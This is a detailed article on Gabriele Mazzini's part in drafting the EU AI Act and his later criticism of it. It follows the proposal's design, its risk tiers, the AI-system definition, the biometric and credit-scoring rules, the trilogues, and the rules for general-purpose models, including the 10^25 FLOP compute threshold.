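# Gabriele Mazzini: drafting the EU AI Act and criticising it afterwards

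## Mazzini's career and the preparation of the proposal, 2017 to 2020

Gabriele Mazzini is a lawyer and former European Commission official who led the drafting of the 2021 proposal for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024) applies across all sectors of the economy, with stricter requirements for uses of AI that create more risk. Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024, the month the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal. He has since told audiences that the law is more complicated and less clear than it should have been.

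Many people had made that complaint before him. The Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung interviewed Mazzini in September 2025, and the think-tank writer Erixon called the interview remarkable in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*. Erixon had been hearing and voicing the same concerns for four or five years, but he was struck that they now came from the Act's "architect and lead author". People give weight to Mazzini's opinion largely because of that title, so it helps to know what he did and what the title can cover.

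### An official who left and came back

Mazzini entered EU service in 2001. According to the European Law Institute's conference brochure *Digital Revolution* (2018), he spent two years at the Court of Justice and then worked in the Legal Service of the European Parliament from 2004 to 2009. He then moved to the United States, where he added a master's degree from Harvard Law School to his Italian law degree and doctorate in criminal law, and stayed until 2017. For five of those years he worked at the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in several sub-Saharan countries under the economist Jeffrey Sachs. He also advised start-ups in New York. He told Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, that his interest in technology and policy began at the project. He told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that he saw there how technology could bring healthcare,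 energy or schooling to places that had little of them.

He joined the Commission, the EU's executive, in August 2017 as a policy officer at DG Justice and Consumers (a directorate-general, or DG, is roughly the Commission's equivalent of a ministry). There he worked on liability rules, which determine who pays when a product causes harm, and on whether AI called for changes to them. He later became team leader for the AI Act at DG CNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy. In January 2024 he added a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the programme of a Harvard conference that February, Euroconf's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024), lists both roles. He resigned from the Commission five months later. The notes to SHIFT's podcast episode *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025) link the resignation to his worries about how the law would work in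 practice and affect European competitiveness.

### Who writes an EU law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. It sends its proposal to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each works out its own amended version, and the law passes only if both adopt an identical text. Negotiators usually reach that text in trilogues, informal meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission. The Commission explains its proposal there and suggests compromises, but only Parliament and the Council vote on the result. The Commission can still withdraw its proposal, and the Council ordinarily needs unanimity to amend it against the Commission's will.

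This took more than three years for the AI Act. Mazzini's slides for a talk in Zurich, *EU AI Act* (2025), list the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021, the Council's position on 6 December 2022, Parliament's position on 14 June 2023, and then four trilogue meetings between July and December 2023.

Even the Commission's proposal has no single author in law. Officials write a draft, other departments comment on it, and the Commissioners, the politicians who head the institution, adopt it together. A team leader ranks some way below them. At DG CNECT the director responsible for AI policy was Lucilla Sioli, whose profile at the European Internet Forum lists policy development on AI among her duties. "Lead author" can therefore mean that Mazzini worked out much of the design and ran the drafting, but not that he decided what the Commission would propose, still less what Parliament and Council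 would pass.

Descriptions of Mazzini's role differ on this point. On his own slides, he claims authorship of the "AI Act proposal". The host of a 2024 interview, the Ralph Bunche Institute's *How can we reach international consensus on AI regulation?*, introduced him as co-author of the 2020 White Paper that preceded the proposal, and as the person who "designed and co-drafted" the proposal. The OECD's speaker biography, *Gabriele Mazzini*, goes further, stating that he "designed and led the drafting" and was then the principal adviser in the negotiations with Parliament and Council. Samila calls him chief architect and lead author of the whole Act, which overstates his role. In the 2024 interview, Mazzini explained that the initial proposal had no rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and that Parliament and Council added them.

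None of these descriptions is an official statement of who did what, and some are hardly independent of each other. The Ralph Bunche Institute's introduction matches, nearly word for word, the biography in European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, so both probably come from one note, perhaps his own. Erixon offers a little outside support. He disagrees with Mazzini about where the law's faults lie, but remembers him from the early discussions as a thoughtful official with a good grasp of the technology and its consequences for policy. All of this evidence fits the modest account that Mazzini was the proposal's lead drafter and an adviser afterwards. On that account, when he compares the proposal with the final Act, he is comparing his own work with other people's changes to it.

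### The 2019 essay

Mazzini wrote a long paper on AI and EU law before he began drafting the AI Act. In an interview, Aurora Live's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024), he dated the paper to 2018, when he was still working on liability. In another, EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*, he recalled several months of intense research and said that he "grew into the role" of lead author from there.

The essay, whose title begins "A System of Governance for Artificial Intelligence", came out the following year as a chapter of more than fifty pages in *Digital Revolution*, edited by De Franceschi and Schulze (2019). The volume grew out of a conference near Venice in April 2018, where Mazzini had twenty minutes to describe the latest EU developments on AI and robotics. The Commission adopted its first AI strategy the following week.

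The chapter covers four bodies of law that already applied to AI. The first is product safety, which appears under a heading about "the risk of tension" between that law and AI. Part of this section discusses how safety relates to risk.

Product liability comes next, and the headings cover points where rules from 1985 are hard to apply to software. Under the EU rules of the time, a product was defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect, and the injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is hard to do when even the system's maker may struggle to explain how it works. Mazzini also discusses the "later defect" defence, which freed a producer from liability if the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. This defence is sensible for a toaster, but a system that changes through updates, or by learning from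 new data, may well become dangerous only after it goes on sale.

The part on consumer protection covers information duties, fair contract terms and the "average consumer", the reasonably attentive and well-informed person EU courts use as a standard when deciding whether a commercial practice is misleading. That standard does not fit well with AI that can aim a different message at each individual.

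Data protection takes up the most space, about twenty pages. Mazzini first asks whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers the inferences and predictions that an AI system generates about people, and what legal status such knowledge has. He then works through the GDPR's article on automated decisions almost phrase by phrase. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts that require such a decision and for explicit consent. Each of those conditions has its own heading, and the last heading covers the disputed question of whether a person can demand an explanation.

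The chapter has no separate part on the "system of governance" in its title. Three pages of conclusions follow the survey, and no heading refers to a new statute, a new regulator or tiered risk classes. Discrimination law has no heading either, although Mazzini later gave discrimination as one of the main reasons for regulating AI in hiring and lending. Copyright, which became an issue in the final Act, is also absent.

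On his 2025 slides, Mazzini lists among his original objectives the aim to "build on and leverage what exists". The essay supports this recollection, which would otherwise deserve some suspicion because it came after the project had gone badly. It shows that existing law was his starting point, and the volume's preface dates from July 2019, before the Commission had begun work on a proposal. Whether the aim survived the preparation is less certain. Erixon remembers Mazzini trying, in discussions about the Act, to explain how many other laws already affected AI, and adds that the analyses underlying the proposal contained very little on the matter.

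### The mandate and the White Paper

In 2018 the Commission's approach to AI still consisted of strategy and advice. It appointed 52 experts from industry, universities and civil society, who published their Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019, and it opened an online forum, the AI Alliance, for anyone else. The guidelines were not binding, and the experts stated expressly that they were not legal advice. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, found that the guidelines, like other documents of this kind, overlap with existing law without making clear how the two should fit together, and offer general aspirations with little procedure for carrying them out.

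The political push for legislation came in 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for President of the Commission, promised to put forward legislation on "the human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. Mazzini's slides call this the "2019 political mandate". By his own account, he did not start the project. But he was prepared for it, because he had already spent about two years on the subject, which few other officials had done.

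Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019. On 19 February 2020, within the hundred-day deadline, the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out options and invites comment before any legal text exists. The Commission did not try to prepare a law for every sector of the economy in so little time, and the proposal took another fourteen months.

The first half of the White Paper, the "ecosystem of excellence", covered money, research and skills, and the second, the "ecosystem of trust", covered rules. The argument for the second half was that people and companies will adopt a technology more readily if they have reason to believe it will not hurt them. Mazzini has repeated this argument ever since, shortening it on his slides to "trust as enabler". In a companion report on safety and liability, the subjects of the first two parts of his essay, the European Commission found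 that the EU's existing framework was robust, but that AI and robotics were changing the characteristics of many of the products it covered. The work on liability later separated from the AI Act and became its own proposal in 2022.

The most important idea in the White Paper was a test for which applications needed new mandatory rules. An application would count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and its particular use was likely to produce such risks. Hospital appointment software meets the first condition but not the second, because a scheduling fault will not normally do anyone serious harm. Applications that failed either condition would have stayed under existing law alone.

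The sector condition was a problem because a biased hiring tool does the same damage to an applicant at a clothing chain as at a hospital, but a filter by sector would catch only the hospital's tool. The Commission anticipated this in the White Paper and made exceptions. It proposed to treat recruitment and remote biometric identification as high-risk in every sector. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

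The Commission then asked for comments, and two of the responses came from organisations that study the risks of AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford backed the ecosystem of trust and warned that accidents and misuse could destroy the confidence the industry needed to grow. The Future of Life Institute, in *Additional Comments on European Commision White Paper on AI* (2020), thought that checks before sale could reduce the risks. But it stressed, as the Commission had acknowledged, that people cannot always determine in advance what an AI system will do, so an assessment made before sale may no longer describe the product in use.

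The Commission dropped the two-part test in its April 2021 proposal. It listed specific uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and no longer asked first whether the sector was risky. It is hard to establish how much the consultation contributed to this change. The exceptions in the White Paper were already a step in that direction, and Mazzini does not particularly credit the respondents in his recollections. He told Aurora Live that stakeholders tend to argue from their own interests and that their input did not always fit a law meant for all sectors. He also said it had been clear to him from the beginning that the rules should follow the use case, which fits the proposal better than the White Paper he co-wrote, where the sector came first.

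## How the April 2021 proposal was designed

In Brave's *The EU's AI Act*, a podcast from around early 2024, Mazzini recalled starting the design alone, shutting himself in at home for about two weeks to work out "the whole architecture". Others in the Commission then checked whether the concepts were sound. He and a couple of colleagues divided up the drafting, and he kept the text consistent. He admitted that he had started with many misconceptions about AI, which engineers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre helped him correct.

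Mazzini also explained the proposal in papers for lawyers. *The Proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which he wrote with Scalzo, covers the proposal's key concepts. *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (Mazzini and Bagni, 2023) applies the proposal to banks.

### Four tiers, sorted by use

The proposal sorts AI systems into four tiers by what people do with them. The first tier consists of a few banned practices. The second is high-risk systems, which a provider may sell only after meeting set requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use appears on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. In the third tier, the only duty is to inform people, for example that they are talking to a chatbot or that a video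 is a deepfake. The fourth tier covers all other AI and adds no new duties, although the Commission wanted to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

Mazzini usually speaks of three tiers, leaving out the fourth, which carries no obligations, but he told the Ralph Bunche Institute that most uses of AI belong in that fourth tier. His examples were spam filters and software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. Mazzini notes on his slides that the tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to disclose that it is a machine.

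Mazzini had several reasons for regulating uses of AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, and he saw no point in having one rule against discriminatory AI in schools and another for workplaces. He also wanted a law that would last, and a list of uses goes out of date more slowly than a list of technologies. Finally, the approach made it clear that a manufacturer was responsible for the finished product, wherever its models or data came from and whether or not they were open source.

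In *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021) identified a weakness in that last idea more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. If a company sold an AI system with many possible uses, a customer might build it into something high-risk. The seller would have little influence over how the customer complied, and the customer might know too little about the system to comply. Ebers and colleagues asked the Commission to specify who was responsible for what.

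### AI as a product

In his slides, Mazzini calls the proposal "99% product legislation", with simple rules for most of the bans and for transparency. The description is fair, though the percentage is rhetorical. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety that is part of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard model for product law.

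Under this model, a company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, starts with the requirements in the law. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system and keep logs. It must also give users proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The proposal stated these requirements in general terms. It also required training data to be "free of errors", which Ebers and colleagues considered technically unfeasible. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

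The detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A standard might specify which tests for bias a company should run. The company may choose another method, but if it follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The proposal then requires a conformity assessment. For nearly all the listed uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system. The proposal provides for an outside body only for certain biometric systems, while AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark (the symbol found on toys and chargers), enters the system in an EU database and may sell it in every member state.

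Under the proposal, the company would have to monitor the system after the sale, report serious incidents within 15 days and repeat the assessment if it changed the system substantially. National market surveillance authorities would check compliance. They could inspect training data and, if they gave reasons, source code, and they could have a system withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine would be €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would issue opinions and recommendations but have no enforcement powers.

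Ebers and colleagues doubted that this would work. National authorities had enforced the GDPR very unevenly, and the proposal gave them only vague requirements to enforce. It also gave a rejected job applicant no right to complain to the authority or to sue the provider.

### Can product law protect rights?

The Commission chose product law because the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, whereas Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets it harmonise national rules so that goods and services can circulate. Mazzini similarly told Samila that the Commission wanted one set of rules for AI products across the EU, so that the products could move freely and people could trust them.

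Many legal scholars think the model is poorly suited to protecting rights. Engineers can measure how hot the handle of a kettle gets and agree on a limit. But if the ranking software recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, whether that is unlawful depends on the job and the employer's justification. Statisticians have several definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, so a standard on bias would have to choose between them. Ebers and colleagues objected to leaving such choices to private standards bodies, which voters do not control and courts can hardly review. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise cautions that standards oriented towards fundamental rights are "not self-evident".

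Product law also tolerates some remaining danger. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), a provider identifies risks, applies controls and accepts the remaining risk if it is judged acceptable, which is "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Kaminski (2026) questions the decision to treat AI systems as products when they could be seen as bureaucratic processes. This matters for the ranking software, which could pass every check before sale and still do harm if an employer sets a bad cut-off score or never reads the low-ranked applications. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue more cautiously that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions.

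Mazzini has partly answered these scholars in interviews, though not in direct reply to them. He told Samila that the law stays at a high level and relies on standards so that engineers can keep developing solutions within a stable framework. In the Brave podcast he said that people underestimate how much the GDPR already protects them from abuses of AI, although it never mentions AI. On this view, the new law catches faulty systems before they are sold, while older laws give individuals their rights.

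This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing individual rights, since the rejected applicant can still rely on privacy and discrimination law. It is a weaker answer on standards, because somebody has to decide how large a gap between men and women the software may show, and those older laws do not supply a general figure. The standards have also come late. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that Parliament approved in June 2026, give this delay as one reason for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

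### What counts as an AI system

A law that regulates uses of AI still has to define AI, because its rules apply only to AI systems. Mazzini called the definition one of the most challenging questions the Commission faced, as scientists do not agree on one either. The Commission started from a 2019 OECD definition that countries outside the EU had already accepted. The definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

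The Commission made two important changes to the OECD wording. It added "content" to the list of outputs, so that programs that generate text or images would be covered. When Mazzini explained this in 2024, he used the example of ChatGPT, which was released after the proposal, but the word was already in the 2021 text. The Commission also considered the OECD wording too vague for a law, so it attached an annex of techniques, which listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches.

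According to Mazzini, the aim was to exclude traditional programming and cover only systems complex enough to be hard to trace. The annex did not achieve this, because it listed statistical approaches, which include methods older than the computer. Ebers and colleagues complained that the definition covered "almost every computer program". They could accept this breadth for the bans, since the kind of software used makes little difference to a victim of manipulation. But the high-risk requirements were a response to machine learning's opacity and dependence on data, which simple algorithms mostly lack.

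The final Act has no such annex. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

A basic credit-scoring model is a good test of the two definitions. In logistic regression, a bank takes its past loans, each labelled as repaid or defaulted, and a program finds the weights that best fit this record. For a new applicant it then calculates

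p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are facts about the applicant, such as existing debt and missed payments, the b values are the weights, and p is the estimated probability of default. The bank turns down applicants whose p is too high.

Under the 2021 text, this model was an AI system because it used a statistical approach to make a prediction, and it was high-risk because credit scoring was on the list. Whether it is an AI system under the final Act is less certain, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) can be read either way. One paragraph mentions logistic regression in a passage on systems that fall outside the definition. It says that such systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. But the guidelines also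 describe basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, and the bank's program learns its weights from data. The program also fits their description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and then classifies new cases.

The paragraph that mentions regression is about software that speeds up or approximates established optimisation methods, and its examples are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth. It probably should not be extended to lending, because a bank could then avoid the credit-scoring rules by choosing an older technique, leaving the applicants it refuses with less protection.

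The guidelines have not settled what counts as an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic in the examples, although it expected businesses to welcome an exclusion for regression. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to another paragraph, which excludes some machine-learning systems because a basic statistical rule could perform as well. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

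### The bans and police facial recognition

The European Commission's proposal, *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), contained four bans. Two covered manipulation, one through subliminal techniques and the other through exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, but only if the system was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A third stopped public authorities from giving people social scores that disadvantaged them unjustifiably or in unrelated contexts. Ebers and colleagues thought these bans left gaps because private companies could still score people and many manipulative systems cause other kinds of harm.

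The fourth ban was on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, for example to check passers-by against a watch list. On his slides, Mazzini excludes this ban from his description of the prohibitions as simple, and with good reason. The proposal allowed police to use the technology in three situations:

- to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children;
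- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify suspects in any of the 32 categories of offence covered by the European arrest warrant, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

A member state had to permit such use in its own law, and a judge or independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, although in urgent cases approval could come later. Ebers and colleagues expected ordinary police work to meet the third condition regularly. They also criticised the ban for not covering private companies or identification from recordings after the event. The proposal treated remote identification outside the ban as high-risk.

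Parliament wanted a full ban in June 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The final rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, instead keeps narrower versions of all three exceptions. The first now covers missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A terrorist threat must be genuine, and either present or foreseeable. A suspect's offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years and be on a new list of sixteen, which the legislators based on the arrest warrant's list of 32.

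The procedure is stricter too. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system before using it, although in an urgent case they can register it later. If they start without approval, they must request it within 24 hours, and if the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the system's output alone.

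These are rules of police procedure, which fit oddly in internal-market law. Ebers and colleagues had asked how banning a state activity could remove barriers to trade. The final Act has a second legal basis for such rules, the treaty article on data protection. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists three bans on police uses under that article and all other bans under the internal-market article.

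### Credit scoring, from proposal to law

Mazzini and Bagni trace one high-risk use, credit scoring, from the proposal into the negotiations. Banks use AI for many purposes, including investment advice and high-frequency trading, but the Commission listed only the scoring of individuals as high-risk. A wrong or biased score can keep someone from getting credit and, as a result, housing. Mazzini and Bagni acknowledge that machine learning can predict defaults better than older methods because it uses more information and finds more complicated patterns. Machine learning can also make the score harder to explain.

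Banks already had to follow detailed rules on governance and risk, so the Commission tried not to make them do the same work twice. A bank that complied with banking law would automatically satisfy the provider's duty to have a quality management system and the user's duty to monitor an AI system in operation. Other new duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and incident reporting, still applied, but the bank could fulfil them through its existing procedures.

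Financial supervisors would also act as market surveillance authorities. The European Central Bank (ECB) objected that it could not check products because its mandate is to supervise the soundness of banks. The Council accepted this and gave the job to national supervisors, who would pass relevant findings to the ECB.

The proposal exempted small providers that built a scoring system for their own use. Parliament deleted the exemption after some stakeholders demanded "same activity, same risks, same rules". The argument is sound for applicants, since a biased score from a small lender harms them as much as one from a large lender. But the deletion also removed a concession to small firms, and Mazzini later told Samila that the Act's help for smaller firms was not bold enough.

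Parliament and Council both added life and health insurance to the list, although the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, had argued against including the sector. Mazzini and Bagni published their paper in November 2023, while the negotiations were still going on. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) includes most of the changes they described.

| Point | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
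|---|---|---|
| Scoring of individuals | High-risk | High-risk, except systems for detecting financial fraud |
| Small providers' own use | Exempt | No exemption |
| Life and health insurance | Not listed | High-risk when used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals |
| Firms whose existing duties count | Banks | Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law |
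| Quality management | Banking rules suffice | Financial rules suffice, except for risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting |
| Check before use or sale | Part of banking supervision | The provider's own internal check |
| Supervisor | Financial supervisors, including the ECB where applicable | National financial supervisors, unless a member state chooses another suitable authority |

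The final Act also requires banks to assess how a high-risk scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, which the proposal did not. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) credits Parliament with securing this requirement, and argues that the Commission had emphasised fundamental rights without adequately building them into its risk model. Most private companies that use high-risk AI do not have to carry out the assessment, but those that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance do.

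## How the text grew and gained rules for general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2024

Parliament and the Council changed the rest of the proposal much as they had changed the credit-scoring rules, closing gaps, making a few exceptions and adding duties. The Act published in July 2024 fills 144 pages of the Official Journal and contains eight bans, up from four in the proposal. Mazzini told Spence that the two institutions "kept adding to it" when they should have been refining it. That describes the result well enough but is less fair to the Council, which spent much of its time narrowing the text.

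### What the Council and Parliament wanted

On his slides, Mazzini associates the Council's position of 6 December 2022 with a narrower scope, more emphasis on innovation, and simpler compliance. He associates Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 with a broader scope, more safeguards for rights and privacy, stricter rules for police and national security, and rules for foundation models.

The Council's text mostly supports his account. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states dropped statistical approaches from the definition of AI and excluded national security, defence and military uses from the law. They removed three police and border uses from the high-risk list, including crime analytics and checks on travel documents. They also added a filter, so that a system on the list would not count as high-risk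 if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), judged the result more business-friendly than the proposal. The lobby group BusinessEurope (2022) praised the new definition and the filter but remained "gravely troubled" that the law would limit the use of AI in Europe.

Mazzini's summary wrongly lists the bans among the things the Council narrowed. The Council did loosen the ban on police facial recognition. But it extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, whose omission Ebers and colleagues had criticised in 2021. It also protected people from manipulation that exploits their social or economic situation, added insurance and critical digital infrastructure to the high-risk list, and let anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach.

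In Parliament, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties led the work, and three others contributed. Their text banned several practices that the Commission had allowed, including emotion recognition in some settings and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to shift a product safety law towards fundamental rights. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted it in autumn 2023.

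### Mazzini's part in the trilogues

The three institutions opened their negotiations on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing for national ambassadors that October, lists further meetings on 18 July and 2 and 3 October, and one planned for 24 October. The last meeting began on 6 December and ended in agreement on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. Mazzini's count of four trilogues between July and December is therefore right, although it leaves out the opening session in June.

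His OECD biography mentions that he had an advisory role in them, but it is harder to establish what else he did. He told Samila that "we had to answer very quickly" the question of how to separate the most powerful models from the rest, which suggests that he worked on that part of the text. He also continued to explain the law in public. MIT AI Ethics & Policy's *Conversations about the AI Act* (2023) announces two events that April, at MIT and Harvard, where he was to discuss it with technical researchers.

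The Commission, Mazzini's own institution, helped to write the rules for general-purpose AI. A negotiating draft of the chapter from 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal", so Commission officials wrote at least one version. This complicates Mazzini's account, although he is right that Parliament and the Council wanted the rules and voted for them. The draft does not name the officials, and he may or may not have been one of them.

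### Did the rules come from ChatGPT?

Mazzini says the new chapter was a response to events that followed the proposal, which had no rules for foundation models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before the Council adopted its position. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Parliament added foundation models to its text three months later. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which draws on his 2025 newspaper interview, also cites the electoral calendar. The mandates of Parliament and the Commission were due to end in 2024, everyone wanted a law before then, and the legislators added a new section to a nearly finished text.

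Agence Europe's *Despite “major battles” ahead* provides independent evidence for the deadline. It reports that Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, stressed in spring 2023 that the institutions had to finish before the mandate ended.

The Council had already been working on general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, drafted an article on the subject. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the article was meant to keep such systems out of the law unless somebody put them to a high-risk use. A company that built a hiring tool on another firm's language model would have had to meet all the legal obligations itself.

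The French presidency reversed this six months later. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), required the maker of any general-purpose system that *might* serve a high-risk use to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, documentation and accuracy. The maker also had to give its customers the information they needed to comply. It could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, but only in good faith, and it had to act if it learned that customers were misusing the system. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. The chapter on general-purpose AI in the final Act has no such exemption, although Mazzini has since said the Act should have offered this kind of relief.

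The Czech presidency softened the French version. Some requirements would apply only after the Commission had held a consultation, studied the likely effects and adopted a separate act adapting them to general-purpose systems. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release of ChatGPT.

Mazzini's statement to Samila that Parliament and the Council introduced rules "with the emergence of ChatGPT" is thus wrong about the Council, but it is right about a different change, which his slides describe as a move from "AI applications" to "AI models". The Council's drafts had followed the logic of the proposal, in that a general-purpose system had duties only because somebody might use it for purposes such as hiring or lending. After ChatGPT, the legislators put duties on the model itself, whatever anyone used it for, and more duties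 on the most capable models. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), in The Regulatory Review, takes a similar view and concludes that the risk-based approach "collapsed" when models that cut across sectors arrived.

Other observers welcomed the growth of the law. CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary from a Brussels think tank published two weeks before the final deal, calls the proposal "rather minimalistic". Like Ebers and colleagues, its author thought that the Commission had overlooked how many firms contribute to one AI product. A law aimed at whoever sells the finished application would have spared the technology giants and burdened small European companies. Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament whom Gstrein and colleagues cite, argues on related grounds for starting with the model, because its developer can deal with a problem such as language bias before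 it reaches every product built on top.

But CEPS agreed with Mazzini about the procedure. The Commission's impact assessment had not considered any of these additions, and legislators can hardly gather evidence or consult the public in the middle of trilogues. CEPS suggested leaving the details to a new AI Office, or warning companies that binding rules would follow if specific problems persisted. The procedural objection is the stronger part of Mazzini's case, and it does not depend on who thought of general-purpose AI first. The Council had planned to study the effects before applying its rules, but the final deal put the duties straight into the law.

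### Two tiers of duties

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Providers of these models have four basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. Providers of open-source models, who publish the weights and other key information under a free licence, are exempt from two of the basic duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

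| Duty | Most models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
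| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption makes practical sense because anyone can already inspect much of an open model. But publishing the weights does not reveal the training data, so the copyright duties remain.

Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the many products that rely on the model. A company can show that it meets its duties by following a code of practice, which the legislators left to be written later.

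### The compute threshold

Nobody had a reliable test for which models were dangerous enough to belong in the upper tier. The negotiators chose to measure the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Mazzini called this "the only somewhat clear criterion" available. He told Samila that compute reflects both the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data.

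A common approximation shows how:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose that a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

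This is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A second company uses the same data for a model with 400 billion parameters:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second model is above the threshold. The first company could also cross it by training a model of the same size on about 24 trillion tokens.

Mazzini said President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 "played a key role in our thinking". The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share their safety test results. Mazzini told the Ralph Bunche Institute that EU officials were in touch with their American colleagues at the time.

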